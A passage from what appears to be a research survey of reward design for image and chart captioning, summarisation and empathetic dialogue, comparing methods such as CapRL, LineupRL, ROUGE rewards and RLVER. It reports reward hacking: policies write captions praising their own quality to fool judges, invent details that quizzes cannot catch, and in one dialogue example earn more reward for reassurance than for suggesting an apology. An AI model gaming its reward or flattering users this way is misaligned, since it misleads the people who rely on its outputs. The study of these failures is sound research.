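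Prism is almost the same task as the reward, and its reader was a fine-tuned version of the one used in training, so good results on it are expected. The captions' value as training data is stronger evidence. Vision-language models trained on a million CapRL captions averaged 59.7 over 12 benchmarks, compared with 57.1 for models trained on DenseFusion, an earlier caption collection. Training on CapRL captions of DenseFusion's own images gave 59.9, so the difference did not come from better images.

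The two judge rewards failed in opposite ways. UnifiedReward had been trained on short captions and gave them higher scores, so the policy's captions shrank until it wrote only a colon and the word "description". Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave higher scores to long captions, and the policy wrote long passages unrelated to the image, including repeated claims that the caption was of high quality. Such claims don't raise a reward based on a quiz, because they don't help the reader answer questions such as what colour an object is. Xing and colleagues conclude that judge rewards are fundamentally unreliable, but results from two judges of about 3 billion parameters are weak evidence for that.

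### Two captions with the same score

Suppose a photograph shows a café table with a red cup on it, a dog asleep underneath, three chairs and a sign that gives the closing time as six. The quiz has four questions. What colour is the cup? Which animal is under the table? When does the café close? How many chairs are there?

- **Caption A:** A dog sleeps under a café table with a red cup on it. A sign says the café closes at six.
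- **Caption B:** A dog sleeps under a café table with a red cup on it. A sign says the café closes at six. A waiter stands in the doorway, and rain runs down the window.

The photograph shows no waiter and no rain. Both captions let the reader answer the first three questions, but neither mentions the chairs. If the reader guesses wrong about the chairs both times, both captions score 0.75 and get the same advantage in GRPO, so the reward does not discourage inventing the waiter and the rain.

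This reward can even encourage guessing. Suppose the policy cannot tell how many chairs are in the image. If the caption leaves out the number, the reader has to pick one of four options at random and is right 25% of the time. If the caption says "three chairs" and this has a 40% chance of being true, a reader who trusts the caption will answer correctly 40% of the time. Stating a guess as fact therefore increases the expected reward whenever the guess is more likely to be right than a random choice among the options.

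In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem during training with a quiz reward. They found that correctness, the share of a caption's claims that the image supports, dropped markedly in the later stages while the reward kept rising. However, the finished CapRL model scored only slightly lower on correctness than its starting model, 66.9 compared with 67.8.

In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result on another test. Factuality rose from 79.3 to 80.5, while coverage (how much of the image a caption describes) rose from 59.3 to 73.7. The model they tested has exactly the same Prism scores as CapRL, so both groups probably measured the same model. For images, the quiz reward seems to add a lot of coverage with little or no loss of accuracy.

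### Rewards that look for invented details

CapRL++ extends the quiz to video and adds two terms to the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{quiz}} + \alpha R_{\text{format}} + \beta R_{\text{length}}$$

The length term is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls linearly to 0 at 3,072. Without it, the captions kept growing, and more than 30% hit the length limit during training. The format term applies to video captions, which include a timestamp for each event. Half of it depends on the share of timestamps that are well formed, and the other half on whether they are in chronological order.

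Neither term checks whether a claim is true. The length limit leaves room for more than a thousand words, so it wouldn't penalize caption B for the waiter. After training, video captions covered much more but also contained more errors. On Dream-1K, which compares a caption's events with those in a reference, recall rose from 33.4 to 45.4 and precision fell from 89.4 to 82.3. Yang and colleagues note that some of the apparent errors may be true details missing from the references. But they had already allowed for that on this benchmark by using denser references and looser matching, so at least part of the drop probably reflects real errors.

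#### Completeness and correctness

CCCaption adds a separate reward for accuracy. Its completeness reward is a quiz like CapRL's, with an average of ten questions per image from four different models. For the correctness reward, the caption is broken into at most five claims, and a judge that can see the image scores each one between 0 and 1. The total is

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{complete}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{correct}}$$

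with $\alpha$ set to 0.05, which Tang and colleagues explain by the rarity of invented details. If the judge makes no mistakes, caption A gets 1 for correctness, while caption B gets 0.6 because three of its five claims are true. The totals are about 0.99 and 0.61, so the policy now has a strong reason to leave out the waiter and the rain.

A weakness is that the judge is Qwen3-VL-2B, the same model the policy starts from. If the policy mistakes a shadow for a waiter, the judge may well make the same mistake.

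Training with each reward separately gave a surprising result. These scores are from OCRBench, which tests the reading of text in images:

| Reward | Quiz accuracy | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Rewarding completeness alone hardly affected correctness, and even raised it on a set of charts. Rewarding correctness alone lowered quiz accuracy by almost ten points. A policy can avoid mistakes by saying less, and here that did more harm than making things up.

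#### Comparing claims with another caption

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses a reference caption to find the places where something might be wrong. Gemini 3 Pro writes the reference. During training, the same model lists the points on which the policy's caption and the reference differ, checks each point against the image, and records which caption is wrong and how serious the error is. An error can be an invention or an omission. The reference has no special authority, since the image can show that it is the one at fault. One version of the reward is

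$$R = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{E_{\text{policy}} - E_{\text{ref}}}{w_{\max} D}$$

where $D$ is the number of differences, each $E$ is the sum of a caption's errors weighted by severity, and $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight. A caption with the same weighted errors as the reference scores 0.5.

Suppose the reference for the café photograph is faultless and mentions the chairs. Caption A then differs from it by one omission, and caption B by one omission and two inventions. If every error has a weight of 1, both captions score 0, because they are wrong on every point where they differ from the reference. If omissions have a weight of 1 and inventions 1.6, caption A scores 0.19 and caption B scores 0.06.

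The weights had a clear effect in training too. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model with three sets of weights for mild, medium and severe errors, and counted the errors per caption on 160 images that people had captioned:

| Severity weights | Invented details | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

The last row has 0.86 fewer inventions per caption than the first, but 0.43 more omissions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the caption is for.

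The researchers also had Gemini 3 Pro give each caption a single score from 0 to 10. Invented details quickly became rarer, but the captions got much shorter and left out more. Gemini is far stronger than the judges in CapRL's comparison, so a stronger judge doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of drift.

Gemini also produced the error counts, which depend on whether it is given the human caption for comparison. In one model's output, it found 1.52 inventions and 0.80 omissions per caption with the human caption, and 0.97 and 0.44 without it. In a check by three human experts, 87% of its individual verdicts were right.

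#### The image as the source of truth

*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also combines a reference caption with the image. A judge looks for facts in the reference that the policy's caption omits, and for claims in the caption that contradict the reference. It then checks each problem against the image, and goes by the image when the reference disagrees with it.

In their analysis, the judge catches an invention only if the reference covers the same point. If the reference says that the doorway is empty, the judge can catch the waiter, but if it never mentions the doorway, the waiter goes unnoticed. Suppose that an image has $N$ points to describe, that the reference covers $m$ of them at random, and that a caption makes $e$ errors, also at random points. The probability that the judge misses all the errors is

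$$\prod_{j=0}^{e-1} \frac{N-m-j}{N-j}$$

If two of 20 points are wrong, a reference that covers five of them at random has a 55% chance of missing both errors, and one that covers ten has a 24% chance. A shorter reference catches fewer errors, but the policy still does best by making none. Lu and colleagues conclude that a weak reference slows learning but doesn't change what the policy eventually learns.

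That conclusion depends on the points being random, but real captions tend to cover the same prominent things. The problem could be worse in the second round of VCap training, where the references came from the model trained in the first round. Those references may leave out the points where the policy tends to invent details.

The image also mattered less than the design suggests. One round of VCap training raised the starting model's factuality score from 76.3 to 81.5. The score still reached 81.4 when Lu and colleagues hid the image from the judge, but it stayed at 76.3 when they removed the reference caption instead. This agrees with the finding in *ClaimDiff-RL* that a judge overlooks many errors when it has no other caption for comparison.

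The next table shows coverage and accuracy before and after training. The tests differ between rows, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

| Training | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CapRL++, video | 33.4 → 45.4 | 89.4 → 82.3 |
| CCCaption, images | 50.1 → 52.8 | 70.2 → 70.6 |
| VCap, images | 71.3 → 74.2 | 76.3 → 86.4 |
| VCap, video | 71.7 → 83.6 | 88.2 → 86.3 |

Image captions can become more complete and more accurate at the same time. VCap's video captions gained coverage but lost some accuracy, although its reward penalizes errors. A video contains more events that a model can confuse, and a long video may be harder for a judge to check.

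### Picking one series out of four

*LineupRL* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to time series, which are sequences of measurements such as the daily flow of a river. A quiz works badly here because current models write poor questions about charts. Of 95,329 questions from one model, only 27.9% passed a check against the actual numbers, and nearly all of those were only about identifying the right stretch of time.

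LineupRL asks the reader to identify the series:

1. The policy, again Qwen2.5-VL-3B, sees a line chart and describes it.
2. A text-only model with 14 billion parameters, the verifier, gets the caption and four series as raw numbers, one of which is the series in the chart.
3. The verifier picks the series that it thinks the caption describes.
4. It repeats this with the true series in each of the four positions, and the reward is twice the share of correct picks.

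The reward reflects the quality of a caption only if the verifier needs the caption to tell the true series from the three wrong options, or distractors. When the distractors were made by shuffling, reversing or rearranging the true series, the verifier picked the true series 72.5% of the time without reading any caption, compared with 25% for guessing. The altered copies were easy to detect, so even a useless caption would have earned a high reward.

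Zhang and colleagues therefore used other real series of the same length with the most similar mean, spread, minimum and maximum. When they instead chose real series at random, the verifier made fewer mistakes during training, but the captions were worse on every test. Random series usually differ in their general level, so the policy could earn the reward by stating that level and had little incentive to describe the shape.

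LineupRL was compared with other ways of training the same model. Identification is the share of picks that two models not used in training got right. Content match is the share of reference captions that follow from the policy's caption, as judged by a separate model. BEDTime and CaTS-Bench are collections of captioned time series.

| Training | BEDTime, identification | BEDTime, content match | CaTS-Bench, identification | CaTS-Bench, content match |
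|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 0.296 | 0.751 | 0.352 |
| Imitation of a 72B model | 0.570 | 0.281 | 0.760 | 0.408 |
| Quiz, as in CapRL | 0.448 | 0.286 | 0.599 | 0.299 |
| Judge's score | 0.544 | 0.118 | 0.694 | 0.033 |
| LineupRL | 0.709 | 0.400 | 0.886 | 0.611 |

LineupRL also beat the 72-billion-parameter model that supplied the captions to imitate. Training with the quiz made the captions worse on all four measures, so the quiz's success with images depends on having a model that can write good questions about them.

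LineupRL's captions also did well on a test that resembles its reward less than identification does. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to forecast a series from its caption alone. For Australian electricity demand, the forecasting error was 0.575 with captions from the starting model, 0.339 after that model was trained with a judge, and 0.204 after it was trained with LineupRL.

The case study shows how the policy exploited the judge. The judge had access to the true numbers and graded each caption from 1 to 10, with instructions not to reward length. After 410 steps, the average reward had reached its maximum, and soon the captions for a given chart had almost identical rewards, which left the policy nothing to learn from. For a series of 12 values, the judge-trained policy filled much of its caption with claims that the description was exact and complete enough for anyone to redraw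 the chart. Similar passages ended 99.9% of its captions and made up 43.8% of the text. LineupRL's captions contained none, and its caption for the same series was the shortest of the three in the case study.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the line-up still doesn't check every statement. A false claim lowers the policy's reward only if it leads the verifier to choose another series. The caption that best identifies a series may also not be the best description of it. On CaTS-Bench, a text-only model that read the raw numbers wrote captions with an identification score of 0.991, above LineupRL's 0.886, but its content match of 0.535 was lower than LineupRL's.

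### Useful to a machine, useful to a person

Developers often want captions as training data for other models. Models trained on CapRL's captions score better, which is direct evidence that the captions are good for this purpose. There is less evidence about how well they serve people.

In CapArena, a judge model compares two whole captions of the same image. Tang and colleagues report that its rankings correlate highly with human preferences. The model scored −6.9 before CapRL training and 17.6 after it, where 0 means as many wins as losses. Training a model to write captions for a machine reader therefore seems to improve them in ways that people would also notice, unless the judge gives more weight to detail than people do.

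Lu and colleagues compared captions that VCap and four much larger models wrote for 500 images. A judge model flagged possible errors, and human annotators confirmed or rejected them. VCap had the fewest confirmed omissions, 4,137 compared with 7,997 for GPT-5.4, and only one model had fewer confirmed false claims. But VCap's captions averaged 1,511 words, while the other models' averages ranged from 351 to 497. The annotators checked facts, so the study doesn't show whether readers would want captions that long. Even on factual quality, VCap's reward agreed with the human ranking for only 61.1% of pairs, with ties counted as agreement.

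The two kinds of reader differ most in how they handle length. A person may stop after the second sentence, while a language model can use a fact in the fortieth. A quiz also gives every question the same weight, so a caption would earn as much for the colour of the cup as for a fire in the café's kitchen. A blind person looking for somewhere to sit would care most about the chairs, which captions A and B both leave out. Developers could write questions for a particular kind of reader and set a much lower length limit, which would probably bring the reward closer to what that reader wants. They would still need a separate check for invented details such as the waiter, because someone who relies on a caption usually can't see that they are false.

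Researchers can also test usefulness directly on people. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which staff in a neonatal intensive care unit chose better treatments when they read written summaries of a baby's measurements than when they looked at graphs. In that setting, an invented drop in heart rate could change the treatment, even if no quiz question covered it.

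## Rewarding summaries for accuracy, coverage and length

A summary is easier to check than a caption in one respect, because its source is also a text. *Accuracy* is the share of the summary's claims that the source supports. *Coverage* is the share of the source's key facts that the summary contains. Suppose an editor picks out five key facts from the news item about Mill Road bridge:

1. The bridge closes to cars on 3 March.
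2. The council expects the work to take nine months.
3. Engineers found corrosion in two of the six supports.
4. Buses 12 and 40 will take about 15 minutes longer.
5. The council still needs £1.1 million of the £4.2 million cost.

One summary gives only the closing date and the bus delay. Another makes ten claims. Eight come from the article, including all five key facts, but the article doesn't support the other two, that a lorry damaged the bridge and that cyclists can still cross. The last column of the table gives the harmonic mean, a common way to combine two scores. It stays close to the lower score.

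| Text | Accuracy | Coverage | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two claims, both supported | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Ten claims, eight supported | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| A copy of the whole article | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The copy gets full marks without summarising anything, so the reward has to account for length. A program can count words, but it can't determine how many a given reader wants. A passenger at the bus stop may need only the first summary, while a journalist may want all five facts.

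The coverage and accuracy scores also depend on decisions that no program can make alone. Somebody has to choose the key facts, and the bus passenger, the taxpayer and the worried parent would each choose different ones. It can even be unclear whether the source supports a statement, for example when a summary presents the council's estimate of nine months as a certainty.

### ROUGE as the reward

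Early researchers avoided these decisions by rewarding overlap with a human-written summary. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They trained a small neural network on news articles by imitation, by reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward, or by both. Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

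| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.3 | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.2 | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.9 | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE scores got the lowest ratings. Its summaries often ended in short, broken sentences. One summary, about a motor race, ended with fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has." and "And." but still scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the imitation model's summary. The paper's abstract reports a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and says that people found the summaries better, but these results come from different models.

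Adding imitation to the reward made the summaries readable again, probably because it kept the model close to fluent text, much as a KL penalty does. The summaries could still be inaccurate, and the raters did not score accuracy separately. In the same example, the best-rated model wrote that the driver Jenson Button was someone's team mate in "the 11 races in Bahrain", which the article does not support.

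ROUGE also does little to discourage copying and padding. Taking the first three sentences of each article gave a ROUGE-1 score of 39.2, higher than the imitation model's. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of words, as the reward, nearly all the summaries ran to the maximum length and many stopped mid-sentence.

One response was to add more rewards. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, combined a version of ROUGE that favours important words with a reward for entailment, meaning that one text follows logically from another. People rated 100 of the resulting summaries more relevant and more readable than those of an earlier model. The entailment reward worked better with ROUGE than alone.

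### Human preferences and the point where they turn

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, replaced ROUGE with a reward model trained on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary. They largely fixed the length by keeping only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, and called the balance between length and coverage an arbitrary decision.

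People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this method to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times its size. Coverage improved more than accuracy or coherence. Part of the gain came from longer summaries, since correcting for length lowered the larger trained model's win rate by about five points, to roughly 65%. The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary and shortened it in the same edit, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

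Stiennon and colleagues then tested stronger optimization by training a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with KL penalties ranging from strong to weak. People compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Summaries improved when a policy moved slightly away from the starting model. As the policies moved further, people's preference for their summaries fell increasingly short of what the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences, so choosing a summary at random would have been better than choosing the highest-scoring one.

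This probably happened because the reward model was trained on a fairly narrow range of summaries, and a policy under a weak penalty can write summaries far outside that range. Researchers have since fitted scaling laws to curves of this shape.

ROUGE did worse in a similar test. The researchers sampled several summaries and kept the one with the highest score, instead of training a policy, and increased the number of samples to optimise harder. With ROUGE as the score, human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. Its rankings matched human preferences on about 57% of pairs from the imitation models, but on only about 50% of pairs from the model trained on human feedback, which is the level of chance and below the reward models' 62%.

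### Topics and a target length

More recent methods try to measure coverage without a human-written summary. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, trained a model with half a billion parameters to summarise several documents at once. Their reward compares topics:

1. A larger language model lists the main topics of each source document, ten for news articles and five for scientific abstracts.
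2. The same model lists five topics of the policy's summary.
3. A program turns each topic into a vector and measures the similarity $M_{ij}$ between source topic $i$ and summary topic $j$.

With $n$ source topics and $m$ summary topics, the two scores are

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j M_{ij}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i M_{ij}$$

Coverage is high when every source topic has a close match in the summary, and precision is high when every summary topic has a close match in the source. The topic reward is the harmonic mean of coverage and precision, averaged over the documents.

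A second reward handles length:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \exp\left(-\frac{|L_{\text{target}} - L|}{L_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

where $L$ is the length of the summary. A summary of the right length gets 1, one that is twice too long gets 0.37, and one that is five times too long gets 0.02. In early trials some summaries did reach five times the target. Counting tokens controlled the length much better than counting sentences, presumably because a policy can keep to a limit on sentences by writing longer ones.

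These are the results on Multi-News, a collection of news articles with human-written summaries. All the reinforcement learning runs included the length reward.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Topic coverage | Topic precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 0.513 | 0.622 |
| Small general reward model | 33.1 | 0.492 | 0.583 |
| Topics | 39.6 | 0.540 | 0.676 |
| ROUGE | 41.4 | 0.533 | 0.670 |
| Imitation | 43.2 | 0.529 | 0.665 |
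| Topics and ROUGE | 43.5 | 0.543 | 0.683 |

The model trained by imitation had a higher ROUGE score than the one trained on topics alone, but GPT-4.1 chose the topic-trained model's summaries in 121 of 200 comparisons. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence of better topic alignment, which is also what the reward measured. Two of the researchers read 200 summaries from the trained models and did not find them stuffed with topic words.

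Topic precision does not measure accuracy. A summary that says a bridge will close and one that says it will stay open have nearly the same topics, so they receive nearly the same reward.

The researchers considered measuring accuracy with SummaC, a metric based on whether each sentence follows from the source. It sometimes gave human-written summaries lower scores than summaries from an untrained model. The model's summaries closely followed the first paragraph of a source document, so each sentence had strong support, even though a good summary would draw on all the documents.

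### Two metrics that have to agree

A metric with known flaws may still be useful if another metric can catch some of its mistakes. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, combined SummaC with SBERTScore, which compares the meanings of sentences using vectors. Their method works like this:

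1. The model writes two similar summaries of a document, for example its most probable and second most probable ones.
2. Each metric picks the summary with the higher score.
3. If the metrics disagree, a program discards the pair.
4. The model trains on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation.

Turning scores into choices avoids having to decide how many points on one metric are worth a point on the other. Using similar summaries also makes the preference more likely to reflect a difference in facts rather than style. The filter removed between 27% and 37% of the pairs.

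Ye and colleagues tested the trained models with AlignScore, another automatic measure of whether the source supports a summary. They also had ChatGPT compare the overall quality of 500 summaries with those from the same model before this training. The results below are for XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries:

| Model | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | Comparisons won by the trained model |
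|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 86.1 | 88.7 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 82.5 | 83.2 | 39.0% |

AlignScore rose for every model, here and on a set of Reddit posts, but ChatGPT preferred the earlier version in seven of the eight comparisons. Its reasons suggest that the trained models left out details to avoid getting them wrong, though Ye and colleagues describe some of those details as unnecessary. A reward for accuracy alone would encourage these omissions whether or not the details were necessary, since leaving out a doubtful claim is a safe way to raise accuracy. Captioning models trained only for correctness also became less informative.

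Training on people's overall preferences (RLHF) instead lowered AlignScore on the Reddit posts, from 84.9 to 73.1 for BART and from 89.6 to 81.5 for GPT-J. ChatGPT still preferred the RLHF summaries to those from the new method.

Requiring agreement helps with errors that only one metric makes. Training Llama with SummaC alone lowered its AlignScore to 84.3 in one setting, while using both metrics and the filter raised it to 87.1. But the filter can't remove errors that both metrics share. Like SummaC, AlignScore is based on entailment, so it may share some of SummaC's errors and make the gains look larger than they are.

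Ye and colleagues had also tried using metric scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. The policy often lost abilities it already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, unless both the policy and the metric were large.

### A price for every claim

Long-form answers raise the same problem without a source document, so a checker has to look for evidence elsewhere. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to break its answer into separate claims and state its confidence in each. An automatic pipeline checks the claims against evidence that it retrieves, and the reward is

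$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k - \epsilon)$$

where $N$ is the number of claims, $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon$ is a fixed cost per claim. If the answer has the wrong format or its claims are irrelevant, impossible to verify or inconsistent with the model's reasoning, the reward is −1. Without the check on relevance, the policy could collect reward for true statements that have nothing to do with the question.

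A claim with probability $p$ of being correct adds $p - \epsilon$ to the reward on average. Liu and Wang set $\epsilon$ to 0.6 in their main experiments, so the policy gains by including any claim with more than a 60% chance of being correct. Applied to the two bridge summaries, with support from the article counting as correct, the reward would be:

| Cost per claim | Two claims, both correct | Ten claims, eight correct |
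|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.0 |

The cost therefore determines how the reward balances accuracy against coverage, and it also discourages padding. At a cost of 1, a correct claim adds nothing and a wrong one loses a full point, so the policy cannot increase its reward by making claims. Liu and Wang found that this setting made their model overly cautious and reduced the share of the expected facts that it included. At a cost of 0.6, each additional correct claim still adds 0.4, so only the relevance check prevents the policy from adding true but trivial statements.

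With Llama 3.1 8B, the full method raised the share of correct claims from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. But training on this reward added only 0.4 and 1.2 points of that improvement. Liu and Wang had first fine-tuned the model to list claims with confidence levels, then used preference training to make those levels match how often the claims were correct, and these two steps had already raised the shares to 89.8% and 64.7%. The comparison with the starting model is also slightly uneven, because the evaluation used the trained model's own list of claims but had to extract claims from the starting model's text.

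The confidence levels may be more useful than the reward itself, because a program can use them to drop every claim below a chosen level before the model writes its final answer. Without retraining the model, it can give one reader a short answer with few errors and another a longer answer with a higher risk of errors.

### What a second model can learn from the summary

Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by what it conveys to someone who hasn't read the post. Training can reward this directly by giving a second model only the summary and testing it, as in the caption quiz.

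*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 generated passages, each with a question and a known short answer. Some passages contradicted common knowledge, so the policy couldn't rely on facts learned in earlier training. The policy wrote a long answer and then a short one. The first reward came from a program that compared the short answer with the known one. The policy received a second reward if a language model could answer the same question correctly using the long answer in place of the passage, and a third for following the required format.

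The second reward turned out to be essential. When Si and colleagues rewarded only correct short answers, the policy learned to copy fragments of the source even when the task called for full sentences. These are the average quality scores that GPT-4o gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three long-form tasks, including summarisation:

| Training | Quality |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3 |
| Reward for short answers only | 23.5 |
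| All three rewards | 79.7 |

The copying also made the automatic faithfulness test meaningless, because a fragment copied from the source is fully supported by it even if it is useless as a summary, so the researchers left that score out.

With all three rewards, the share of XSum summaries in which every statement was supported rose from 64.2% to 74.4%. A summary fails this test if it contains one unsupported statement, so a summary that says less can pass more easily. The reward for the long answer depends on a single question, and an answer that copied the whole passage would normally earn it too.

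In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, Berthon and van der Schaar (2025) tested summaries on predictions instead of facts from the text. Their policy read a student's answers to 50 arithmetic questions and summarised what the student knew. A second model used only that summary to predict whether the student would get 20 new questions right, and the accuracy of its predictions was the policy's reward. Copying the old answers into the summary is less useful under this reward, because a list of them doesn't explain what the student will do next.

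The students in the main training experiment were simulated, so the researchers knew which skills and misconceptions each one had. Training made the summaries more specific and more accurate about which skills a student had mastered, but it didn't significantly change how often they included real misconceptions or made-up ones. A misconception such as getting every sum with a 6 wrong may affect only a few of the 20 questions, so a summary that omits it loses little reward. Berthon and van der Schaar could steer the policy to mention misconceptions by adding a separate reward for doing so.

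Raising the summary's length limit also made the predictions more accurate, so this reward still requires a decision about length. As with the caption quiz, someone also has to choose the questions, which determine which facts count towards coverage.

### Are reward models and metrics the same thing?

ROUGE was designed to evaluate summaries and later used as a reward. Much the same has happened with SummaC and SBERTScore. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, because both take a text and return a score that is supposed to match human judgement. They also share weaknesses, such as giving too much credit for length, confidence or style. Yet fewer than 10% of the citations he counted were between the two fields, so researchers in each keep rediscovering the same problems.

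His experiments suggest that reward designers are overlooking useful specialised metrics. A three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters picked the better of two English-to-Chinese translations 86% of the time on hard cases, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, although it did much worse on translations into English. A smaller model trained specifically to judge whether an article supports a summary did so better than any of the language models he prompted. A specialised metric could therefore be a better accuracy reward than a general judge, but a test on finished summaries can't show how accurate it would stay while a policy learns to exploit it.

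Stiennon and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether ROUGE and reward models fail alike, because they optimised against both in the same way. Summary quality rose and then fell in both cases, but it rose much further with the reward models. How the summaries fail seems to depend on what the score leaves out. Optimising for ROUGE-2 led to padding, while optimising for consistency alone led to missing details.

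Gehrmann does see differences between metrics and reward models. A metric usually measures one quality with a definition that other researchers can reuse, while a reward model has to cover many tasks and may include a company's own rules, such as when to refuse a request. Developers also tend to test reward models on whether they give the better of two outputs a higher score. This ignores the gap between the scores, which can affect the size of the update in reinforcement learning.

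He therefore recommends that the two fields share methods but keep separate measures, because a score no longer reliably indicates quality once a policy has been trained to raise it. If Paulus and colleagues had also evaluated their models with ROUGE alone, they would have chosen the one whose summaries people found hardest to read.

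## Rewarding dialogue by the reactions of simulated and real users

Some conversations have a goal that a program can check. In *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems*, Strub, de Vries and colleagues (2017) trained a model to play GuessWhat?!, a game about a photograph. One player, the oracle, knows which object in the photograph is the target. The other player asks yes-or-no questions and then picks an object from a list. The reward was 1 for the right object and 0 for any other.

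Strub and colleagues trained three small networks on games between people: a policy that asked questions, an oracle that answered them, and a guesser that picked an object based on the dialogue. They then trained only the policy with reinforcement learning. On new photographs, its success rate rose from about 38% to 52% of games, or from 45.0% to 62.0% of the human rate. The policy also learned to stop after about four questions, although the reward did not penalise longer games.

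The reward was exact, but it depended on two models that made mistakes. In tests, the oracle answered 21.5% of questions wrongly and the guesser picked the wrong object 36.2% of the time. The policy adapted by asking mostly about types of object and positions in the picture, which the oracle was likely to get right. Its vocabulary shrank from 2,893 words to 1,194. A human partner could have answered subtler questions, but training did not reward the policy for learning to ask them.

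Practical tasks often have goals that are harder to define. In τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents, a program checks whether a shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers. They called the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program failed, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it passed. Known errors in the benchmark may explain part of the disagreement.

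A conversation about a family quarrel has no expected final state, so researchers have used the other person's reaction as the reward when training models for such conversations.

### An emotion score as the reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a model to comfort simulated users. RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. The simulated users come from SAGE, a test for chatbots that Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, had built at the same company, Tencent. Training works like this:

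1. A language model invents a person with a persona, a background story and a goal for the conversation. The person also has a hidden intention, such as wanting praise, and must not reveal it.
2. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, replies to the person's message.
3. DeepSeek-V3 plays the person. It writes out what the reply was trying to convey, whether the reply fits the goal and the hidden intention, and how the person feels about it. It then raises or lowers an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points.
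4. DeepSeek-V3 writes the person's next message in a tone that suits the new score.
5. The conversation ends when the score reaches 100, when it falls too low or when the turns run out. The final score divided by 100 is the reward.

Suppose that a simulated user called Marek missed his sister's wedding because he wrote down the wrong date. His hidden intention is to hear that he was not at fault. The conversation might go like this, with invented numbers:

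| Policy's reply | Change | Emotion score |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 50 |
| Asks how he found out | +4 | 54 |
| Suggests that he apologise to his sister | −8 | 46 |
| Tells him that anyone could mix up a date | +10 | 56 |

If the conversation ended there, the reward would be 0.56. Without the suggestion to apologise, it would have been 0.64.

Wang and colleagues trained on 500 scenarios and tested on 100 others. Their best version used PPO and wrote out its reasoning before each reply. They also tested it on casual chat, where simulated users talk about everyday subjects:

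| Model | SAGE benchmark | Casual chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| The same model, after training | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 62.7 | 83.0 |

The trained model almost matched GPT-4o on the benchmark but remained 19 points behind it on casual chat. It beat o3 by 16.5 points on the benchmark but trailed it by 20.9 on casual chat. Much of what the model learned therefore seems specific to the kind of conversation it trained on, though it also gained a substantial 24 points on casual chat.

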